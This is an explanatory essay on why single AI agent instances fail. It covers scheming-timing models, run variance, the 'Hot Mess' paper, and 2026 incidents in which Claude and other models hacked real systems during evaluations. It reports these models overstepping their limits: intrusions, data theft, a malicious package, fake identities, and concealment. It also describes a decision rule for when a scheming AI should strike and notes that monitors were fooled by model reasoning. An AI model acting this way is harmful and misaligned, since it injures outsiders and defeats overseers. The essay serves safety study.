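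### When fixing small failures hides a larger one

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects AI systems to fail badly from time to time, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. He worries that precautions could be expensive and that people may not be able to organise a response until they have seen a clear warning shot. He adds that if developers do well at "nipping small failures in the bud", there may be no medium-sized warning shots.

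Whether fixing small failures prevents serious ones depends on what the developers fix. Suppose an agent that pays a company's invoices sometimes pays a supplier twice. The developers might discover that it mistakes a slow reply from the bank for a failed payment, and correct that. Or they might just block second payments to any supplier on the same day. Either change would stop the complaints, but with only the block in place, the agent would still misread slow replies. On a payday when the bank's computers are slow, it could pay thousands of employees twice. By then, managers might have raised its spending limit after months without a complaint.

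Training can have the same effect. Christiano argues that if developers give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best strategy for any system that seeks influence. Each correction removes the behaviour that developers could see, but not necessarily the tendency behind it.

Christiano made the remark in passing and offered no evidence for it. Events in 2026 don't fit it especially well, because developers did not catch small failures thoroughly enough to prevent larger ones. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into the systems of real companies, and those incidents were medium-sized warning shots, serious but survivable. His point may become more relevant if developers respond by getting much better at stopping small incidents.

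### Why a scheming system might act too early

Waiting is dangerous for a scheming system too. Training may change its aims by accident, even if the developers never suspected them. The developers might also correct the system deliberately or replace it with a newer one. A system that expects to be replaced within months can't count on becoming stronger later. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and followed it with Mythos 5 in June.

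A simple decision rule captures the trade-off. The system should act now if

chance of success now > chance of success later × chance of surviving unchanged until then.

Suppose an attempt has a 5 percent chance of success today and would have a 60 percent chance later. If the system has only a 5 percent chance of surviving until then with its aims intact, waiting gives it a 3 percent chance of success (0.60 × 0.05). It does better to act now, and 95 percent of such attempts would fail. If its chance of surviving is 50 percent, waiting gives it a 30 percent chance of success, so it stays quiet.

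Acting early and waiting are equally good options when the chance that the system's aims survive the wait is one in twelve, or about 8 percent. If the wait is a year, the system would have to face about a 19 percent risk of losing its aims every month before acting early made sense. That rate is high, but not absurd for models that developers retrain and replace every few months. If the next model inherits most of the old one's aims, the old one may leave the attempt to its successor. A system that understood its own training well enough might also be able to protect its aims from change, which would favour waiting, but nobody has shown that a system could do this reliably.

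If the system has more than two dates to choose from, it should keep waiting as long as its chance of success grows faster than the risk of loss reduces it. Suppose the risk is 30 percent a year. If the chance of success doubles each year, waiting another year multiplies the overall chance, including the risk of loss, by 2 × 0.7, or 1.4. If the chance grows by only 20 percent, the multiplier is 1.2 × 0.7, or 0.84, and the system should act now. By this reasoning, early attempts come mainly from systems that have stopped improving, and the systems with the best prospects stay hidden longest.

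The rule leaves out a lot, including the consequences of failure. A system that tries and fails will probably be deleted, and its developers will examine similar models much more closely. The rule also leaves out cooperation with people. A system could trade its work for something it wants, argue openly for its aims, or ask for legal protection.

These omissions can reverse the result. In an invented example, a system values full success at 100, failure at 0, and a modest bargain with the developers at 10. With a 5 percent chance of survival, acting now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 3, so the system should take the bargain. With a 50 percent chance of survival, waiting is worth 30, so it should wait. A reasonable alternative may therefore prevent reckless early attempts without discouraging a patient schemer. People would then see fewer warning shots from a system that was still dangerous.

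### Overconfident systems

The rule also assumes that a system knows its own chances of success. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) thinks many won't, and argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that the first attack will come from whichever system overestimates itself the most. The post is named after a video-game player who charges in before the team is ready.

In titotal's simplest simulation, 1,000 scheming AI systems each estimate how long they must prepare before attacking. The right answer is ten years, and the estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two, so most systems are roughly right. But the system with the lowest estimate attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years, long before it is ready. With ten systems, the first attack typically comes after about 7.5 years, which is still too early. A properly prepared first attack becomes reasonably likely only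 with three systems.

Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, so the chance that no system attacks early halves with each additional system. It is 12.5 percent for three systems and about 0.1 percent for ten.

A second simulation releases new models over five years, with later models needing less preparation and making better estimates. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. titotal also looked for conditions under which the argument fails. It failed when early systems judged the task so difficult that even the overconfident ones planned to wait for decades. More capable systems then arrived and attacked competently before the early ones acted. The argument would also fail if one system went from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful so quickly that weaker systems had no time to try first.

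titotal describes the simulations as illustrations and the numbers as guesses. The weakest assumption is probably that every system makes its own independent estimate. A thousand instances of one overcautious model are all likely to be overcautious together. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so the number of truly separate estimates could be closer to three than to 1,000. titotal counts successive versions of a model as different systems, which raises the number somewhat, but a new version that inherits most of its predecessor's training may inherit its judgement too.

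Some early failures would not require an AI to scheme. titotal expects people to misuse AI for smaller goals, such as robbing a bank or taking over a company, long before anyone could use it to take over the world. A well-meaning system could also kill people by mistake. For example, a military drone could take paintball players for soldiers. The public might react to an accident as strongly as to an attack, and titotal points to Chernobyl, which held back nuclear power for decades. The argument from misuse and accidents is the more convincing half of the case for warnings, because it doesn't depend on how a scheming system would reason. Individual runs can also go wrong at random, and with so many running, some will fail publicly.

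### What an early failure can and can't reveal

An early failure is most informative when it has the same cause as the larger failure people fear. In July 2026 Epoch AI mentioned a case from AISI in which someone had accidentally given a model an impossible cybersecurity exercise. The model tried to get into the computers running the test, which set off a security alert. Nobody was hurt, and the model was one of the capable ones that people worry about. The incident showed a tendency to keep trying when a task can't be done by permitted means, and a company could take that into account before giving a similar model access to its payroll.

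A failed attack by a weak or overconfident system shows that some systems will attack, but it can badly mislead people about how hard such attacks are to stop. The first attackers will tend to be the worst judges of their own ability and may be poor at everything else. A security team that had stopped twenty of them could easily conclude that its defences were good, when all twenty systems had attacked before they were capable enough to succeed. titotal acknowledges this danger but expects people to notice it if the attacks keep getting stronger. That seems right if there are many attacks and someone compares them, but one or two would be too few to show a pattern.

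Smaller failures also have to be noticed before they can serve as warnings. Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest of the Claude incidents in its own records, and during that time its safety record looked better than it was. Developers missed other early signals in 2026.

A year without failures is good evidence about the risk from clumsy agents if they worked with live accounts under close monitoring, but it is not good evidence about a system that had reason to wait before causing harm.

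For acts that take many steps, the furthest point any attempt has reached is a better early indicator than the number of successes, which stays near zero until late. In AISI's simulation, no model completed the attack before Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.6 had already got halfway through on average.

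## Why would one copy of a model fail while the others behave?

Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated network attack in only three of ten attempts, although all ten used the same weights. Differences like this are normal for AI agents. They explain how one instance can do something harmful that thousands of others, given similar work, never do.

### Same weights, different behaviour

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random using those probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose an agent finds a locked folder, and the probabilities give it a 97 percent chance of asking for permission and a 3 percent chance of looking for another way in. Most copies will ask, but about one in 33 will start writing about another way in and then treat that sentence as the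 beginning of its plan.

Developers can turn sampling off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so the software always picks the most probable token. Identical requests should then produce identical text, but the AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, explains that they often don't. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chips round their calculations. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked, so an instance's behaviour can depend on how busy the server is. *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) gives the company's results for one large model, Qwen3-235B. At temperature zero, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, which first diverged after about 103 tokens. When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer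 affected the calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical.

In real use, instances also receive different instructions, files and tools. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. Cosmetic changes to what the agent saw cut the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs from 61 to 56 percent. Rewriting the instructions to spell out what counted as success raised GPT-5's share from 45 to 58 percent, presumably because the agent no longer had to guess what the user meant.

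Without any such changes, the GPT-5 agent solved about 78 percent of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36 percent in all ten. Removing the randomness did not always help. When the researchers ran three smaller models at temperature zero, two became more reliable and one became less so.

Newer models also vary from run to run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Agents often failed to solve a task consistently even when they were able to solve it, and overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years. Across runs, the agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. The order can matter a great deal. For example, an agent that should copy a database and then delete the original will lose the data if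 it deletes the original first. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to do a task.

An agent's results vary between runs on some tasks more than on others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet agent attempted 87 tasks five times each, and its results differed between runs on only about a quarter of them. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. After a single successful run of each, all 24 would have looked equally safe to delegate.

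### How a small mistake grows

Suppose two instances each have to delete customer accounts that nobody has used since 2020. At the third step, one of them copies the date into its notes as 2025, and that digit is the only difference between the two instances. It works carefully from then on, listing the accounts that meet the test and comparing the list with its notes. It finds no errors, and by the three-hundredth step it has deleted thousands of accounts belonging to current customers.

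*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) uses the term "history error accumulation" for cases where later steps reuse a faulty table or assumption as if it were correct. The results are then consistent with one another but wrong. As runs get longer, agents increasingly make local repairs without rechecking their initial assumptions.

Models also make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues reduced this effect by showing the model only its most recent turns, which works only when the task doesn't depend on anything older. Asking the model to check its own work did not fully remove the effect. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models in those tests reasoned before answering. Reasoning would not necessarily help the agent with the wrong date, though, because its later steps contain no mistakes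 to notice.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

The calculation for the bank's ten trading programs extends to any number of runs. If each of N independent runs has a probability p of failing dangerously, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For a failure that happens once in a million runs on average, this gives:

| Number of runs | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
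|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If each run independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a million runs have about a 37 percent chance of producing exactly one failure and only about a 0.4 percent chance of producing five or more. When something goes wrong, typically one or two instances fail while the rest do their jobs. At this rate, the roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched in 2026 would contain about 480 failures. Making a model ten times safer doesn't change the expected number of failures if people then use it ten times as much.

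The formula doesn't cover correlated failures, because independence means that one run's failure tells us nothing about whether another run will fail.

The formula also uses a single value of p, which can be the average over all tasks if every run draws its task at random from the same mix. But people don't choose tasks at random. An average of one in a million could mean that every task carries the same risk, or that one task in a million fails every time. In the second case, a company that ran the bad task each night would see a failure each night, while its competitors would see none. The uneven results from the Claude Sonnet agent suggest that real risks lie between these extremes.

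Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this unevenness in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict rare failures. They estimate the probability that each request produces a given bad behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemistry or an attempt to gain power. The highest probability they find rises predictably as they try more requests, so they could forecast from a small test which behaviours would appear with up to a thousand times as many requests. A failure that has never occurred in testing may therefore be predictable, provided the test includes requests that come close to causing it.

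### Splitting error into bias and variance

The formula predicts how often some instance will fail, but not what that instance will be doing. It might be confused, or it might be pursuing the wrong goal with great skill. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues tried to measure which is more typical. They did the research in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

The idea began with a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors. Four people listed 60 AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent goal explains an entity's behaviour. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey had only eleven judges, and those who ranked coherence disagreed widely, so it was mostly a reason to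 look for something measurable.

The 2026 paper borrows a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times and the right answer is A. If it chooses C every time, all its error is bias. If it chooses A, B, C and D about equally often, most of its error is variance. Statisticians usually apply the formula to many separately trained models, but Hägele and colleagues apply it to repeated runs of one trained model, which makes it relevant to instances. They define error incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance:

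error incoherence = variance ÷ error.

The score for a set of questions is the summed variance divided by the total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes in every run, and a score near 1 means its mistakes vary from run to run.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times.

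### Longer runs and larger models

The clearest result is that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. On one question about disconnection, which the researchers picked for its unusually high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers almost every time they asked.

Models often reason longer on hard questions, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question. They split the runs at the median length and found much higher error incoherence in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both. The difference therefore can't be explained simply by longer runs coming from harder questions. The comparison doesn't prove that length causes the inconsistency, because on some questions a long argument may leave room for more plausible answers than a short one, whichever model is answering.

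Giving the models a larger reasoning budget improved their accuracy and slightly lowered error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers worked better. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. An agent can't easily use this method once it has started acting, because some actions, such as sending a payment, can't be undone.

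Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors were more consistent than smaller models' errors on easy questions, but about as inconsistent or more so on the hardest ones, a trend the researchers call noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

The researchers also built a small experiment in which they knew the goal exactly. They trained models to imitate a program that walks downhill, one fixed step at a time, to the lowest point of a curved surface:

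f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b).

Here x is the current position, b is the lowest point and the matrix A determines how steep the surface is in each of four directions. The models had about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and learned from 20,000 example walks. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, relying on its own predictions.

Error incoherence rose as the walks went on. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but they reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The models always chose the most probable digit, so the variance came from the different starting points, not from sampling. The experiment therefore tests how reliably models pursue a goal, and only indirectly tests why identical requests turn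 out differently.

### The forecast of industrial accidents

The researchers predict from these results that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In a revised summary from February 2026, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't present this prediction as reassuring. They also warn that a model could consistently pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers trained into it, and they call for more research on this.

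Part of the paper's argument is theoretical. A language model moves from one state to the next as it writes, and it takes intensive training to make those moves serve one fixed goal. Random deviations also add up over a long run unless something corrects them. Both points are plausible, but companies do train agents intensively to finish long tasks, and the paper doesn't test how much that training offsets these effects.

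### Objections to the word "incoherence"

The blogger RobertM replied soon after publication with *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case (and the blog post is worse)*. The post objects that the paper departs from the ordinary meaning of "incoherent", which is muddled and self-undermining, because under its definition a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent. RobertM also imagines a very capable model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error would be variance, but that would be no reason to trust it.

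He also thinks that in most of the experiments on model size, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models', and that the paper emphasises the exceptions. He points out that the small models in the downhill experiment missed the lowest point because they lacked skill, so the result is weak evidence about a capable model with bad aims.

One of the authors replied in the comments that the name "incoherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author also said that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still used "incoherence" when the paper appeared at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, but the current version uses "error-incoherence" throughout.

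In a longer reply, an author defended the paper's substance. On the disputed effect of size, the author noted that two of the three settings in the main comparison show more intelligent systems making less consistent errors. But those two are the survey, which gathered eleven people's opinions, and the downhill experiment, which used very small models. The evidence for working language models is mixed.

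### Why a rare failure always scores as incoherent

A yes-or-no task shows how far the measure can depart from the ordinary meaning of the word. Give a run a score of 0 if it behaves and 1 if it fails, so that the ideal score is always 0. If the model fails with probability q, its average score is q. Then

- bias² = q²
- variance = q(1 − q)
- error = q² + q(1 − q) = q
- error incoherence = q(1 − q) ÷ q = 1 − q.

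A model that fails every time scores 0, one that fails in half its runs scores 0.5, and one that fails once in a million runs scores 0.999999, almost the maximum. The score doesn't depend on what the model does when it fails. Suppose a payroll agent, once in a million runs, opens a bank account, changes forty employees' payment details, sends itself their wages and deletes the log. It would get the same score as an agent that types gibberish into the payroll system equally often.

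The paper's own measures give nearly the same result. For software repairs, each test of the code scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the researchers square the difference from a perfect result. With a single test, the resulting measure is exactly 1 − q. For multiple-choice questions, the Brier score also gives 1 − q if the failing runs all choose the same wrong answer, and slightly more if they choose different ones. The main measure for those questions uses logarithms, and if each run puts all its confidence in one answer, it is close to 1 for any failure that happens in well under half of the runs.

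This arithmetic can't explain the finding about length. Models fail more often on questions that need long reasoning, which by itself would lower the score in the yes-or-no example, but the researchers found higher scores. The arithmetic could explain some of the rise in scores with model size on hard questions, because a larger model that makes each of its mistakes less often will get a higher score even if nothing else about the mistakes changes.

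### One run with a consistent aim

The author who defended the paper thought RobertM's imaginary model would be much better to have, because any bad goal it pursued would be unlikely to stay the same across instances or over time. If failures vary from run to run, the other copies probably don't share a failing copy's goal, so a company can use some of them to check that copy's work.

The claim about time has less support. The paper compares the outcomes of different runs and doesn't follow one run to see whether its aim changes halfway through. In their first reply, the authors say they did not study whether the errors within a single transcript go together. The agent that wrote down the wrong date would have looked inconsistent beside the other instances, but it behaved consistently from the third step to the last.

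The author also wrote that a scheming model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true if the model acts on its aims in most of the runs researchers measure. A schemer that behaves throughout the tests contributes no error, and one that acts on its aims in one run out of a million scores almost 1.

Sohl-Dickstein argued in 2023 that incoherent AI was less likely to surprise people because its inconsistency would be obvious at every stage of development. That is true of frequent mistakes, but a completely inconsistent failure can go unnoticed if it occurs only once in a million runs. The researchers ran each model about 15,000 times on 500 software repairs, so a failure that rare had roughly a 1.5 percent chance of appearing even once in a model's runs.

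The measure also doesn't account for how much harm an error causes, so a wrong answer about chemistry counts as much as a wrong answer about whether to delete a database. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An average could hide the fact that an agent behaves well 99 percent of the time but causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent.

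The blog post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests a way to investigate why an individual agent failed. The agent may have lost track of a warning it read much earlier, it may never have looked for the danger, or it may have understood the situation and done the harmful thing anyway. An investigator could replay the run and repeat the warning just before the harmful step. If the agent still goes ahead, the investigator could give it an easy way to ask for more information. If it does the harmful thing even then, the failure probably reflects the model's values. The post's author expects few failures to persist through both changes, but hasn't run the test.

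## What happened when single Claude instances attacked real systems?

In 2026, Anthropic replayed real runs in a similar way to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The incidents came from seven runs by four different models, and the instances did not coordinate. The fullest account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026.

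### A test connected to the internet by mistake

All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden information, the "flag". An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises, and Anthropic used them to measure how well its models could hack. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the practice machines could reach the open internet because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The instructions also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

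Released Claude models come with filters that block cyberattacks. Anthropic had left these filters off, as testers usually do in these exercises, to measure everything the models could do. The models still had their normal safety training.

In three of the four incidents, Claude turned to outside systems only after it got stuck on the exercise. The exception was Mythos 5, which found a route that may have been the intended solution and followed it onto the real internet.

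### What the runs reached

The earliest incident, in January, involved an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut itself off from its practice target, which made the exercise impossible, and it tried to give up. The command for giving up didn't work because of another set-up error, and the model tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it took control of an outside organisation's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its text allowance.

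In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistakenly attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded all the users' email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account. It stopped when the company's system no longer responded.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where people get most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of those systems leaked login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The model hadn't known the company existed when it published the package. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the model was preparing another when its session ran out of time.

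The fourth model was an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it among real systems. It tried to enter several and got into one. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared that company out of bounds and stopped its attack. In the other six runs, no model stopped because it realised that its target was real.

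### Time to notice

People had plenty of time to step in. Mythos 5 settled on its plan at about action 67 of 1,881 and didn't publish the package until about action 1,400.

There was much less warning with Opus 4.7. It worked on its practice target for about 1,800 actions, found the real company at action 1,816 and began downloading users' addresses at action 1,841. If it worked at a steady pace over a run of 10 to 34 hours, those 25 actions took between 7 and 25 minutes. A supervisor who checked once an hour might have seen nothing wrong at one check and learned at the next that the addresses had been taken.

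Nobody was checking these runs as they happened. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 runs and had identified three incidents by July 24. It tried to contact the three affected organisations on July 27, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

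That search relied on AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. They included the January incident. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

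The wider search is good evidence that attacks this serious were very rare in Anthropic's records, but it relied on an AI reviewer, which can be misled by another model's justifications. Anthropic later tested one of its monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about half of the model's actions when it could see only the actions and their results, but only about 1 percent when it could also read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated.

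### From operational error to misalignment

In July, Anthropic blamed the set-up more than the models. It said Claude had mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise, arguably with good reason. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

By September, Anthropic had changed its view of what the models' written reasoning proved. Mythos 5 had seen many signs that it was on the real internet. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 the result of each action, one at a time and without the rest of the run. They judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system, while the original instance had clearly described only 1 percent that way.

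The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently once it was committed to a plan. Anthropic now describes this as biased reasoning, and also faults the models for recklessness. The comparison supports an idea from the debate about the "hot mess" paper, that other copies of a model can check a failing copy's work. But the monitoring test suggests that they do this much better if they don't read the failing copy's arguments.

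Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When the researchers questioned it at various points during its attack, it said the company was real 89 percent of the time and said it had permission to enter the company's system 75 percent of the time. When they asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

Anthropic still thinks none of the incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network. The set-up error let the models reach real systems, which they then attacked because of the misalignment.

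### Replaying the runs

Anthropic used resampling to find out what had influenced the models. In resampling, researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after changing what it has just read, and count how often it makes the same choice.

In replays that restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent. The share in which it went ahead anyway stayed at about 45 percent. Telling the model outright that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there, although in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

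A reminder to use only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped in only 40 percent. The original instructions contained no such limit, so Mythos 5 had not forgotten one. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model keeps doing something because it is already doing it. The other two models Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern.

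Opus 4.7 acted against the company less often when it was told not to access the system. Evidence that the company was real and had existed for years made almost no difference, and the model still acted against it in about two thirds of replays. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. An explicit ban from the operator reduced it to zero.

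The research model stopped mostly by luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the same moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of cases. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have continued for about 180 actions on average. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

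In another replay, the instructions allowed the same model to abandon a broken task without penalty, and it did so every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. This and Opus 4.6's repeated attempts to quit suggest that some of the attacks happened partly because the models had no working way to stop.

An important weakness of replays is that they begin in the middle of a run that has already started to go wrong, so a model may continue a pattern it wouldn't have started itself.

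### Was an 80 percent failure rate random?

Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises that began from scratch. An AI auditor ran each one and tried to draw out bad behaviour. One group resembled the real incidents, with no solution inside the permitted area. The researchers counted runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Another group consisted of coding and data tasks unrelated to hacking, for which they counted attempts to leave the test environment.

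| Model | Severe harm in hacking exercises | Attempts to leave the test in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst in the hacking exercises. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the test environment more often than Mythos 5 did, according to Anthropic's own figures, although Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try.

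Mythos 5's 82 percent failure rate is hard to call random. Its error incoherence would be only 0.18, so most of its error is bias. Another copy given the same exercise would probably do serious harm too, although chance would affect when it did so and whom it harmed.

Anthropic's records contain seven attacks, or about one per 69 million transcripts. Nearly all the other runs took place in different conditions, and many involved different models. The attacks were rare largely because a capable model rarely had a hard or impossible hacking exercise, an open connection and no clear limits all at once. A company can't work out its own risk from either figure unless it knows how often its agents will face similar conditions.

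Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. More tests of the usual kind would not have revealed the problem, but a handful that included such an exercise would have been enough. If Mythos 5 fails 82 percent of the time, five independent runs would all look clean only about once in 5,300 tries.

Training, which affects every copy, was probably part of the cause, though Anthropic found no single root cause. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one practised on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic chose that one, which it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, the chosen version averaged about 4.1 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning,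 where lower is better, while a version with more of this practice averaged about 2.8.

The auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the 82 percent figure. In every harmful run, the model also said, correctly, that the systems or the people were fake. But Mythos 5 had said much the same on the real internet, so being right in these exercises doesn't show that it could tell real from fake.

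### The UK institute's 122 runs

In a similar incident at AISI, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs between July 25 and July 28, 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. This failure rate doesn't depend on simulated victims. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the live internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters.

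Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs with an incident. That was about 21 percent of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the other incident, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models had no incidents in a combined 44 runs.

With a rate of 21 percent per run, chance matters more than it did in the simulated exercises. A set of ten independent runs of Mythos 5 would show nothing wrong about one time in ten, so a developer who tested the right situation could still miss the problem. Some of the agents had faulty instructions that led them to think the exercise had no permitted solution. AISI doesn't think this fully explains their behavior, because other agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

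In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. When challenged publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This was a worrying difference from Anthropic's own four incidents, in which Anthropic had found no concealment. It still falls short of scheming as defined here, because the agent was deceiving outsiders to complete the task AISI had set, and AISI reports no separate, hidden aim.

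AISI found out on the morning of July 28, when its security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. By then, unauthorised activity had been going on for up to three days, because AISI wasn't monitoring the tests as they ran. It found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

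One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. That counts as communication, so this part of the incident was a coordinated failure, even though the agents had no private channel and nobody had told them to work together. Most of the activity still came from a single agent. Because of the link between runs, the ten failures were not independent, which makes the 21 percent rate less certain.

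Researchers at AISI then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A mistaken belief that everything was simulated can't explain those attacks. The researchers found similar but less prominent problems in other companies' models. They recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when a model says it is in a simulation.

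XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models do better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are in a test. If they do better because they recognise the test, the lower rates may not carry over to real use.

### Smaller failures in ordinary work

In September, Anthropic thought the behaviour in its four incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A month later, it published milder cases from everyday tasks such as searching the web, collecting data and filling in forms.

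Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than the earlier attacks.

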